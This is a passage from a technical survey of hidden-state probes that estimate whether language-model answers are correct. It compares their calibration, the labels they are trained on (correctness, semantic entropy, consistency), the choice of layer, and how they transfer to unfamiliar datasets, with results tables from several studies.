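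Li and Zhu trained HSRM to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. Its output is therefore a ranking score, and someone who wanted a probability would have to calibrate it first.

They tested four sizes of the Qwen3 model on four sets of problems. HSRM matched or beat a 55-million-parameter verifier that reads the solutions as text in 15 of the 16 combinations. A 7-billion-parameter text verifier did better on the harder problems, especially those from AIME, a demanding school competition, but needed roughly 100,000 times as many operations per solution as HSRM. Here, HSRM saves the computation a second model would use to read each solution, but generating the eight solutions takes as much computation as before.

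Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, applied an even simpler probe to judge models, which read two answers to a question, write out their reasoning and pick the better answer. The probe estimates the probability that this verdict is right, using a linear function of the hidden state at the last token, usually from a middle layer. They trained it on 4,000 verdicts to minimise the Brier score. They also told the judges to express any doubts in their reasoning, so that the probe could detect hedging in the text.

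The paper mainly compared the probe with sampling consistency over ten verdicts. The probe needs only one verdict, which explains the paper's roughly tenfold saving. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, on the questions with objectively correct answers in the dataset used for training, the ECE was 0.025 with the probe (on verdicts held out from training), 0.131 with verbalised confidence and 0.208 with sampling consistency. On JudgeBench, a hard set of questions the probe had not seen in training, the figures were 0.077, 0.145 and 0.243.

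The order reversed on RewardBench, an easier set where the same judge was right 89% of the time. The probe's ECE was 0.067, against 0.045 for verbalised confidence and 0.052 for sampling consistency. The gap was much wider for a smaller judge, with an ECE of 0.190 for the probe and 0.007 for verbalised confidence. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probe is conservative, while the judges' habitual overconfidence suits questions they nearly always get right. They consider caution desirable in fields such as medicine, where a confident mistake is harmful.

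A score that is too low is still miscalibrated, and it sends good verdicts to human reviewers unnecessarily. The probe's low scores may also be a side effect of its training data. The 70-billion-parameter judge was right on only 60% to 75% of the training questions, depending on the kind of question, and a probe that had partly learned this success rate would underrate the judge on easier ones.

### What the probe needs in return

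The first requirement is access to hidden states. Commercial services generally return text and sometimes token probabilities, so their customers can use sampling consistency or verbalised confidence. To use a probe, they have to run the text through another model whose hidden states they can access.

Most probes use only a few of a model's hidden states, so they need much less storage than a full set would. One state of 4,096 numbers takes 8 KB in 16-bit precision, and the judge probe needs only one per verdict. Li and Zhu keep at most 100 states per solution, which is about 0.8 MB for Qwen3-8B. For models that reason at length before answering, saving fewer states can also improve the results. When Li and Zhu used only the states from after the reasoning, the AUROC among solutions to the same problem rose from 0.672 to 0.884 for Qwen3-4B.

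Labelling usually takes the most work. The judge probe used 4,000 labelled verdicts. For their largest training set, Li and Zhu sampled 64 solutions to each of 500 problems, which gave them 32,000 solutions to label. This was easy because a program can compare mathematical answers with a known result, and a language model can settle the unclear cases. Training on 25 problems instead of 500 also worked, though it lowered the accuracy of the chosen solutions from 86.2% to 83.4% for the smallest model.

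After scoring about 740 answers, a probe has saved as much computation as generating its training data required. Generating 4,000 training answers of the length in the earlier example takes about 32,000 trillion operations, and each later answer that gets a scoring pass instead of ten new samples saves 43 trillion. This estimate leaves out labelling, which could cost far more than the computation if experts have to check the answers by hand. Researchers can also use the same generated text to train several probes. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) generates its reasoning traces once and reuses them for every probe.

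The confidence estimator has to be trained again for each new model. Li and Zhu trained a separate HSRM for each model, and one trained on Qwen3-1.7B could not accept input from Qwen3-14B, whose states have 5,120 numbers instead of 2,048. Radharapu and colleagues warn that further training of the same judge may also make its probe out of date.

### Cheaper rivals

The strongest argument against the probe is that it should be compared with the answer's sequence probability rather than with resampling. The scoring pass that produces the hidden states also produces the probability of every token in the answer, and the product of these is the sequence probability. A program that saves the token probabilities during generation can compute it without the scoring pass, and it requires no labelled examples.

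P(True) takes nearly as little compute. Ma and colleagues added the true-or-false question to the end of the original response while the model's KV cache was still available, instead of starting a new prompt. This cut the number of tokens to process by 88% on average and gave a similar ECE. However, the cache has to stay in memory. By Singh's figures, the cache for 500 tokens takes about 65 MB for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 8,000 times as much as the single state a simple probe needs. The method therefore suits answers that the program scores immediately, since answers from an old log would need a full pass.

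The probe's good calibration should also count for less because the probe is trained on labelled answers, and the methods it is compared with usually aren't. Radharapu and colleagues describe no similar training for the verbalised and sampling scores in their comparison. Labels can greatly improve the calibration of a raw score. Ma and colleagues used isotonic regression, which learns from labelled answers how often answers with each raw score are correct, and never gives a higher score a lower probability. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of hard arithmetic problems, this reduced the ECE of the average answer-token probability from 0.622 to 0.064. As few as 50 labelled answers gave a substantial improvement.

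Isotonic regression can't move a correct answer above an incorrect one that had a higher raw score, so better discrimination has to come from better information. A probe could justify its extra work by providing that information, but the margins in these two studies are often small. The judge probe had a higher AUROC than length-corrected sequence probability for all seven judges tested, by 0.04 to 0.20. Its lead over verbalised confidence was never more than 0.06, and it did worse for one judge. HSRM chose better solutions than the best simple score, such as sequence probability or answer length, in 12 of 16 settings, but never by more than 2.4 percentage points. That comparison favours the simple scores, because Li and Zhu picked the best one for each setting after seeing the results.

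A probe can also be useful alongside a score that takes less computation. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, adding a probe's score to features taken from the text improved the AUROC for detecting wrong answers by more than chance would explain. Once the hidden states are available, combining the two adds almost no computation to the pass.

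## What the probe is trained to predict

Researchers can train the same probe on the same hidden states with different labels, and the meaning of its score depends on which labels they use. A score of 0.9 may mean that this answer is probably right, that the model usually gets this question right, or only that the model would give the same answer again. These are easy to confuse because they are usually true together, but when a model makes the same mistake every time, only the last is true.

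### Training a standard probe

Training the standard probe, the logistic regression p = σ(w · h + b), means choosing w and b. The researcher starts from n answers, each with a hidden state hᵢ and a label yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and looks for the values that minimise the average cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

For a single answer, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the actual outcome (right or wrong). If the probe gives an answer a score of 0.9, the loss is 0.105 if the answer is right and 2.303 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the weights.

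Suppose 100 answers have identical hidden states and 70 of them are right. The loss is lowest when the probe gives each of them a score of 0.7. A probe therefore estimates the share of correct answers among those with the same hidden state. It can score the right answers 1 and the wrong ones 0 only if their hidden states differ in a way it can use.

A probe with thousands of weights can also fit chance patterns in its training data. For Qwen3-14B, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* fits 5,121 values to about 10,000 answers and penalizes the squared length of the weight vector w to keep the weights small. Kale compresses each hidden state to 128 numbers before training. In Kale's tests, small neural networks did worse than logistic regression. With 600 training examples on factual questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) after answering was 0.104 for logistic regression and 0.331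 for a network with one hidden layer.

All answers to one question should go into the same set, training or test. If a model answers a question ten times and seven of the answers are in the training set, the probe can do well on the other three by recognising the question and predicting the model's usual result on it. Kale avoids this by taking one answer per question, so a 60–40 split of the answers is also a split of the questions.

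If a trained probe's scores are too high or too low, a researcher can correct them using more labelled answers. Platt scaling replaces z = w · h + b with az + c and learns a and c. Temperature scaling learns only T and uses σ(z/T) as the score. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.5 stays the same. Neither method changes the ranking of the answers if a and T are positive.

Platt scaling may work less well on questions unlike those it was fitted to. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* fitted it to Qwen3-14B's verbalised confidence in its TriviaQA answers. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.178 to 0.047 on new TriviaQA questions, but the average ECE on three other sets of factual questions was still 0.294, down from 0.542.

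### Four targets and a repeated mistake

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times who the first US president was, and wants a label for one of the answers. There are at least four candidates:

- Answer correctness is 1 if this answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- Question accuracy is the share of the ten answers that are right.
- Semantic entropy measures how much the ten answers vary in meaning. If the answers fall into K groups with different meanings, and group k holds a share qₖ of them, it is −Σ qₖ log qₖ. It is 0 when all ten agree.
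- Sampling consistency is the share of the ten answers that agree with this one, which estimates how likely the model is to repeat it when asked afresh. (Whether it would stick to the answer after a user objects is a separate matter.)

The table gives the value of each for some possible results.

| The ten answers | Answer to score | Answer correctness | Question accuracy | Semantic entropy | Sampling consistency |
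|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Washington | Washington | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 Adams | Adams | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 Washington, 3 Adams | Washington | 1 | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| 7 Washington, 3 Adams | Adams | 0 | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.3 |
| 10 different wrong names | Adams | 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.1 |

The hard case is a model that answers "John Adams" ten times out of ten when the correct answer is "George Washington". A perfect correctness probe would score this answer 0, but a perfect consistency probe would score it 1, and a perfect semantic entropy probe would predict zero entropy. The consistency and entropy probes would give the same scores if all ten answers were "George Washington", so recalibrating them can't separate the two cases.

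Training on correctness doesn't guarantee a low score for consistent mistakes either. Suppose the hidden states show only that the model is sure of its answer, and that 90% of the answers it is sure of are right. Minimising the cross-entropy loss then gives both Washington and Adams a score of 0.9. The scores are perfectly calibrated because nine out of ten such answers are right, but consistent mistakes get 0.9 too. The probe can score these mistakes lower than correct answers only if the hidden states differ between right and wrong answers that the model is sure of.

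### Training on variation in meaning

Semantic entropy is an attractive label because it can be computed without the correct answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, had each model give its most probable answer to a question and then sampled ten more answers at random. For the short answers, a smaller language model grouped the samples by meaning, putting two together if each implied the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. The researchers divided the questions into high and low entropy at the cut-off that made the entropies within each group as similar as possible. They trained a logistic regression to predict a question's group from a single hidden state, taken either at the end of the question or at the end of the first answer. Once trained, the probe needs no further samples.

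These probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. Part of that success was too easy to achieve, because many questions in BioASQ, a biomedical question set, call for a yes or a no. Answers to such questions can vary little, so a probe can do well on BioASQ just by recognising the type of question.

In a more convincing experiment, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B, with each TriviaQA question, a passage that made the answer easy to work out. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, even though its training data contained no such passages.

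Kossen and colleagues also used the probes to predict errors, and compared them with probes trained on correctness. On the tasks used for training, the two kinds did about equally well, with average AUROC differences of at most 0.03 in either direction. On new tasks, the semantic entropy probes did better in every comparison, by 0.02 to 0.105. They suggest that this could be because uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on outside facts and on marking, which can be noisy and can give different results depending on the method. They also suggest that a correctness probe may learn which subjects the model is good at, which helps little with new subjects.

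A probe can have a better AUROC and still miss every consistent error, as long as most errors come from answers that vary. The ten "Adams" answers would still have the label "low entropy".

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, tried a label that could in principle catch wrong answers that the model gives consistently. They also group sampled answers by meaning, but then show the model one answer from each group as a multiple-choice option, along with "None of the above". The label is the probability the model gives to the option being assessed. If all ten sampled answers were "John Adams", the model would have to choose between "John Adams" and "None of the above", so it could still reject its unanimous answer.

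In tests with Qwen2.5-32B, a probe trained on these probabilities had about the same Brier score as a correctness probe on familiar data and a better one on unfamiliar data. It also beat a semantic entropy probe, but using the Brier score puts that probe at a disadvantage because it was trained to estimate the probability of variation, not the probability of error.

### One answer or every answer to the question

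Answer correctness and question accuracy are both 0 when all ten answers are Adams, but they differ when the model is right only some of the time. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "response calibration" to mean that a score matches the correctness of one answer, and "capability calibration" to mean that it matches the model's accuracy on the question. Yang, Wu and colleagues prove that the best possible scores for the two goals differ unless the model is always right or always wrong on the question. If seven answers are Washington and three are Adams, the best response scores are 1 for each Washington and 0 for each Adams, while the best capability score is 0.7 for all ten.

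If a method gives every answer to a question the same score s, and the model's accuracy on that question is μ, then

average of (s − y)² = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The last term is the variance of correctness across answers. With s = μ = 0.7, the capability error is zero, but the score is still a rather poor predictor of whether each answer is correct. Its average squared error against the individual answers is 0.21, and no other shared score can lower it.

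Yang and colleagues estimated μ from 100 sampled answers per question, for three models and seven datasets. Their linear probe used only hidden states from the end of the question, averaged across layers. In one test, they used the probe to predict the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, which is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ if the attempts are independent. They compared it with an "oracle" that was told whether one sampled answer was correct. For Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems, with 64 attempts, the mean squared error was 0.154 for the oracle and 0.013 for the probe. The oracle does badly because it predicts failure on all 64 attempts after seeing one failure, although the model may well succeed on the next attempt.

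Taking more samples usually made sampling consistency a better estimate of question accuracy, but for gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA the Brier score worsened from 0.127 with 5 samples to 0.141 with 20. Yang and colleagues point out that when a model's most common answer is wrong, extra samples only bring the estimate closer to high confidence in that answer.

Answer correctness is the right target for checking a recorded answer. Question accuracy is better for deciding which model should take a question or how many attempts to allow, and a probe can predict it before the model answers. P(True) and P(IK), from Kadavath and colleagues, differ in the same way, since P(True) is about a proposed answer and P(IK) is about the question alone.

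However, a probe trained on the correctness of individual answers may still learn mostly about questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* tested such a probe on ten answers to each of 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. On TriviaQA, the AUROC for Qwen3-14B was 0.948, but this compares every correct answer with every incorrect one, including answers to different questions. When the researchers compared only answers to the same question, it was 0.650. For both models they tested, the same-question AUROC was lower than the ordinary AUROC on every dataset, by 0.07 to 0.24. Picking the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as taking a majority vote.

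The position of the hidden state may be part of the reason. This probe used the hidden state at the last token before the final answer, after the model had finished its reasoning but before it had processed the answer. The researchers also tried the answer's last token and an average over all the answer's tokens, but chose the earlier position because it gave the most stable results.

### Before and after answering

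Kale measured how much a probe gains from the finished answer. Five open models first estimated their chance of solving a problem without trying to solve it, then answered it and estimated the chance that their answer was correct. Kale trained separate correctness probes on the hidden state at the end of each confidence request. The models always chose the most probable token, so apart from rounding, each had only one answer per question. Answer correctness and question accuracy were therefore the same thing, and the probes differed in the information available to them.

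| Average AUROC | Before answering | Before answering, distilled | After answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Answering helped in all three areas, most in logical reasoning. On factual questions it also reduced the ECE from 0.161 to 0.104. Verbalised confidence usually improved too, but less reliably. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the AUROC of verbalised confidence rose from 0.50 to 0.79 in mathematics but fell from 0.77 to 0.70 in logical reasoning.

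The middle column of the table shows what Kale calls future confidence distillation. This predictor uses only the hidden state from before the answer, but it is trained to predict the after-answer probe's score instead of a right-or-wrong label. It closed between about half and three-quarters of the gap in average AUROC. Training on scores may help because a score of 0.6 or 0.95 carries more detail than a label of 1.

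The distilled predictor is useful for deciding whether to answer at all. Once the model has answered, the after-answer probe is the better choice. Kale estimates that it takes about 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute as a before-answer probe, including the compute for generating the answer. Distillation also passes on the after-answer probe's mistakes, so if that probe gives a score of 0.9 to an error the model makes consistently, the predictor is trained to output 0.9 too.

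### Probe scores as labels for stated confidence

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* also trains the language model to state the probe's score in words. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each training question, each with reasoning and a stated confidence. They replaced the stated numbers with the probe's scores, kept only responses whose wording fitted the new number, and fine-tuned a base model on 10,000 of them. One of the original responses named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe gave this response 0.665, so its new label was 66. That is an improvement, but training on this label still teaches the model to be fairly confident in a wrong answer.

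They repeated the training with other labels, which makes this a direct comparison of targets. The results below are for Qwen3-14B.

| Label for stated confidence | ECE on TriviaQA | Average ECE on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no new label | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Question accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.063 | 0.236 |
| Probe score for the answer | 0.024 | 0.113 |
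| Average probe score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

The model's measured accuracy on a question was a worse label than the probe's estimate, even though it was closer to the model's true accuracy in a later experiment with multiple-choice questions. In that experiment, the typical error on a training question was 0.066 for measured accuracy and 0.255 for the probe. The researchers think the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on what the hidden state contains. Measured accuracy also varies in ways that the hidden state doesn't reflect, and a model can only memorise those variations one question at a time.

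They supported this by testing the order of the labels separately from their values. Labels that kept the order given by measured accuracy but used the probe's range of values left the ECE on the other datasets almost unchanged, at 0.233. Labels that kept the probe's order but used the values from measured accuracy reduced it to 0.145. So most of the benefit came from how the probe ranked the training examples.

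The multiple-choice experiment also tested consistent errors directly. Qwen3-14B answered each test question from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with the options in four different orders, so that the correct one appeared once in each position. This rules out errors caused by a preference for a particular position, such as option A. When the model chose the same wrong answer in all four orders, the average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.89 for every method, including the fine-tuned models. The probe's average was 0.67.

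A perfect correctness probe would have scored these answers 0, but this one would accept most of them at a cut-off of 0.5 if their scores were close to the average of 0.67. The probe does well on the usual measures, with an ECE of 0.030 and an AUROC of 0.857 on the same questions. The high average does not prove that the hidden states contain no sign of the error, since consistently correct answers might score even higher. A stricter test is to calculate AUROC only on questions where all the model's answers agree, so that the probe can't use consistency to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

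### Trained on accuracy, following consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, looked more closely at what models learn from accuracy labels. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. A linear probe produced the predictions, but they also trained a small set of weights added to each model, so the hidden states changed during training. The models also made their predictions before answering. For both reasons, the results are indirect evidence about a probe that scores finished answers from a model with fixed weights.

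The format allowed Yax and colleagues to calculate both targets exactly, without sampling. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Their measure of consistency is

1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities across them. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is about 0.88. The researchers kept whole topics out of training and used them for testing, which is stricter than splitting by question.

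On the test topics, the trained predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for verbalised confidence before training. But in science and medicine, the predictions correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The predictions were much too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option, and they never fell below 25%, the accuracy of guessing among four options.

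This is what we would expect from predictions based only on consistency. When a model spreads its probability evenly over four options, its accuracy is exactly 25%. When it strongly prefers one option, the best estimate of its accuracy is the share of such answers that are right, which is high for a capable model. Its accuracy is close to zero only when it strongly prefers a wrong option, and we can't use consistency to distinguish that from strongly preferring the right one.

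Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The same model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test topics were much closer to the training topics, since all of them were kinds of calculation. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions followed consistency again. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions were closer to accuracy for questions that resembled the training data and closer to consistency for those that did not, although the relationship was loose, with a correlation of 0.49.

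Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can use its internal state to judge how concentrated its answers are on any subject, but needs examples to learn where it tends to be wrong. This fits the results of Kossen and colleagues, whose semantic entropy probes did better than correctness probes on new tasks. It also means that correctness labels are most likely to expose a consistent error if they come from questions close to the one the model gets wrong. A probe trained on answers about US presidents might give the ten "Adams" answers a low score, while one trained on medical questions would probably score them by how sure the model was.

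## The final layer, earlier layers and unfamiliar data

Besides choosing a label, a researcher has to choose which hidden states to give the probe. The final layer is a common choice, and it works nearly as well as any other layer for answers like those in the training data. On unfamiliar data, the choices of layer, tokens and method of marking answers all matter much more.

### What the final layer contains

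The output matrix, which turns the final layer's normalised state into next-token scores, has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the score for token v is

z_v = u_v · ĥ,

where ĥ is the normalised state and u_v is the row for v. A linear probe on the same state computes w · ĥ + b, which amounts to adding one more row to the matrix, for "this answer is correct".

Such a probe can use only information that the next-token scores already contain. Qwen3-1.7B has about 152,000 rows of 2,048 numbers each, according to Kazei. With so many more rows than dimensions, any w is almost certainly a weighted sum of rows, and w · ĥ is then the same weighted sum of next-token scores. For example, if a tiny model has two tokens with the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the probe weights (3, 1) are twice the first row plus the second, so w · ĥ always equals 2z₁ + z₂. The probe can still do better than sequence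 probability because it can combine all the scores, whereas sequence probability uses only one probability from each position.

However, these scores rate possible next tokens, not the answer already given. In the "George Washington" example, the final state at "Washington" gives scores for the token after the name, such as a full stop or the marker that ends the answer. A probe on that state has to use the model's predicted continuation to infer whether the name is correct.

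In a standard transformer, a token's state at every layer except the last also provides information to later tokens through attention. Only the output step uses the final state, so training shapes it purely for predicting the next token. If information that an answer is wrong doesn't help with that prediction, nothing in training preserves it in the last few layers.

Kazei's results for Qwen3-1.7B fit this account. Kazei trained probes on the hidden state just before the first token of the answer. Probes that predicted whether the answer would be correct did best in the middle of the network, while probes that separated refusals from wrong answers did best at the deepest layer. Refusals tend to open with different words from answers, so their next-token scores should differ.

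People use the final layer mostly for practical reasons. Every transformer has one, so there is no need to search for the best layer, and the model has to compute that layer's state anyway to generate text. In a scoring pass, however, a probe on a middle layer can save computation. If the probe uses layer 16 of 32, the pass can stop there and skip about half the computation, but it then gives no token probabilities.

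### Five degrees of unfamiliarity

Earlier papers disagreed about whether probes work on new kinds of data, and they were hard to compare because no two used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, therefore built a common test called ProbeDrift and trained more than 2,000 probes with it. ProbeDrift keeps the test questions the same and changes the training data. For the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the five possible training sets are:

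1. other questions from TriviaQA;
2. nine other datasets, which include both questions and texts to summarise;
3. one other question set, on medicine;
4. three sets of texts to summarise;
5. one set of dialogues to summarise.

Each training set has 1,800 examples, so differences in training set size can't explain the results. The test data consist of three datasets with short answers, averaging about two words, and three with longer ones, averaging about 38 words.

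Stacey and colleagues scored most answers with AlignScore, which uses a small language model to estimate how well an answer agrees with a reference. AlignScore gives a number between 0 and 1 instead of a right-or-wrong label, so they evaluated the probes with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The table gives the average PRR on short answers for probes with SAPLMA's design, trained on hidden states averaged over the answer's tokens.

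| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, middle layer | Llama-3.1-8B, final layer | Gemma-2-9B, middle layer | Gemma-2-9B, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

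The middle layer did better in every row, but by as little as 0.01 for Gemma with nine other datasets. Training on three summarisation datasets worked better than training on medical questions, even though medical questions are nominally the same task as the test and the rows should run from easiest to hardest. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings differ in several ways at once, including answer length and the variety of the data.

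They compared layers more closely on three of the test sets, one of which has long answers. Averaged over the two models, middle-layer states had a PRR of 0.58 on familiar data and 0.27 on unfamiliar data, while final-layer states had 0.52 and 0.06. The unfamiliar figures average two settings. Final-layer states had a PRR of 0.17 when the probe was trained on nine other datasets, and −0.05 when it was trained on several datasets from a different task, which is slightly worse than ranking answers by chance. A probe that used only how strongly each token attends to the one before it had 0.54 on familiar data and 0.21 on unfamiliar data, where it did much better than the final layer.

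These figures come from a single random seed (the starting point for the random choices in training). Stacey and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with five seeds on SciQ, a set of science questions. With training on a different task, the middle layer's lead over the final layer shrank from 0.68 to 0.31. With training on nine other datasets, it grew from 0.33 to 0.43. The middle layer therefore does have an advantage in this test, but the exact size is quite uncertain.

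Across six models, the layer eight above the middle did about as well as the middle layer. Its average PRR was 0.29, against 0.27 for the middle layer, after training on nine other datasets, and 0.17 against 0.20 after training on a different task. Very early layers did poorly. In one model, Qwen-2.5-3B, the middle layer did worse than the final one in both settings (0.09 against 0.22, and 0.03 against 0.11), and the best layer was eight above the middle.

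Familiar data can help in choosing a layer, even though the differences between layers on that data are small. In all six models, the layer with the highest PRR on familiar data had a PRR within 0.1 of the best layer's in both unfamiliar settings.

### The last token or an average

On familiar data, a probe that uses only the answer's last token does almost as well as one that uses an average over the answer's tokens. Across the same six models, their average PRRs were 0.57 and 0.59. After training on nine other datasets, both scored 0.27. The average over tokens was clearly better only after training on a different task, where it scored 0.20 and the last token scored 0.08.

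For Llama and Gemma, Stacey and colleagues also tried using a random token from the answer. It was much worse than the last token on familiar data (a PRR of 0.42 against 0.57) but about as good on unfamiliar data (0.22 against 0.20). This may be because the last token's state partly reflects how an answer ends, and a two-word name ends differently from a summary. Averaging should include only the answer's tokens, since adding the prompt's tokens reduced the PRR to 0.33 on familiar data and 0.07 on unfamiliar data.

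### How the marking changes the result

On the three datasets with longer answers, probes did little better than chance on unfamiliar data when the answers were graded with AlignScore. For Llama, the middle-layer probe's PRR fell from 0.32 on familiar data to 0.03 with nine other datasets. But Stacey and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge instead and showed that the result depends heavily on the grading method. The table gives the middle-layer probe's PRR for Llama's answers to PubmedQA, a set of biomedical questions.

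| Marks used in training | Marks used in testing | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

When GPT-5 marked the answers for both training and testing, the probe's PRR on unfamiliar data was 45% to 67% of its PRR on familiar data. In the third row, a probe trained on GPT-5's marks could not predict AlignScore's even on familiar data, which shows how little the two kinds of mark have in common here. This may be partly because AlignScore gave low marks to answers that said only "yes" or "no". A probe trained on AlignScore's marks can do well by detecting the length of the answer.

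The choice of training marks mattered less for short answers. When AlignScore marked the test answers, training on GPT-5's marks instead of AlignScore's raised Llama's PRR from 0.52 to 0.56 with nine other datasets and from 0.35 to 0.36 with a different task.

Comparisons with human judgement favour the judge models. One of Stacey's team chose the better answer in each of a set of pairs, then measured how well each marking method's preferences matched, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (perfect agreement). AlignScore scored 0.84 on both SciQ and TriviaQA but only 0.32 on news summaries, where GPT-5 scored 0.52. The uncertainty is large because each dataset had only 50 pairs.

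Srey and colleagues labelled answers right or wrong by applying a cut-off of 0.5 to their AlignScore values. These labels matched a person's on 87% of TriviaQA answers but only 60% of SciQ answers, while labels from a judge model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, matched on 98% and 94%. AlignScore may therefore rank SciQ answers quite well and still produce many false labels when a cut-off is applied.

### Falling back on sequence probability

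Sequence probability needs no training, so the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar data doesn't apply to it. On ProbeDrift's short answers, its PRR was 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma. The Gemma score is higher than the middle-layer probe's, even when the probe is tested on the dataset it was trained on. Across both models and all four unfamiliar settings, only one of the methods Stacey and colleagues took from earlier work did better than sequence probability on short answers. That method, which includes sequence probability, scored 0.59 for Llama when trained on nine other datasets.

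On longer answers, sequence probability did no better than chance, scoring −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma. Correcting for length raised these scores only to 0.03 and 0.01. The answers were marked with AlignScore, which may partly explain the low scores here too.

Stacey and colleagues then combined the probe with sequence probability in a method called hybrid back-off (HBO), which relies less on the probe when an answer looks unfamiliar. To measure how unfamiliar it looks, they compute the Mahalanobis distance between its hidden state and the average training state. This distance gives more weight to a difference in directions where the training states vary little. R is then the new answer's rank in distance among the training answers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights are

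weight on sequence probability = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and 1 otherwise;
weight on the probe = 1 − weight on sequence probability.

An answer with R = 0.2 gets 70% of its combined score from sequence probability and 30% from the probe. Before combining the two, HBO replaces each raw score with its rank among the test answers, because the raw scores are on different scales.

HBO gives the probe very little weight. If new answers closely resemble the training answers, their values of R are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probe then has zero weight for half of them, and its average weight is only 1/8.

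That small contribution still helped with familiar short answers, where HBO had a PRR of 0.66 for Llama and 0.67 for Gemma, higher than the probe or sequence probability alone. With nine other datasets, HBO beat sequence probability for Llama (0.61 against 0.57) but not for Gemma (0.61 against 0.64). In the three remaining settings, HBO had the same PRR as sequence probability, so it was robust there because it did not use the probe.

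Ignoring the probe is a mistake when sequence probability doesn't work. On familiar long answers, HBO scored 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma, while the probe alone scored 0.32 for both. HBO also can't score a single answer as it arrives, because it needs ranks within a whole test set. Its output is a ranking score that would need calibration.

A probe can also take the token probabilities as extra inputs and learn how to use them. In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) fed questions and finished answers back through two models and trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, on the middle-layer state at the last token. With Llama-2-7B, the forest's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.80 when it was trained on TriviaQA, 0.67 when trained on a reading comprehension dataset and 0.56 when trained on a commonsense reasoning dataset. Choosing a middle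 layer therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer to other datasets.

Adding four or five features based on token probabilities improved transfer in most of Ha and Vo's tests but made it worse in some. In the failures they examined, the forest gave the new features too little weight relative to the hidden-state features. A probe learns these weights on familiar data, where hidden states are most useful, so it can't learn to rely on hidden states less when the data is unfamiliar. HBO avoids this problem because a fixed rule sets its weights.

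### Nineteen kinds of input

Srey and colleagues compared 19 kinds of probe input on seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes on five of these inputs. The first column shows averages over five models, and the other two show results for Qwen3-8B alone.

| Input to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same answer type | New answer type |
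|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer, last token | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Average over all tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Attention to the prompt compared with the answer | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Average token probability | 0.572 | 0.585 | 0.571 |

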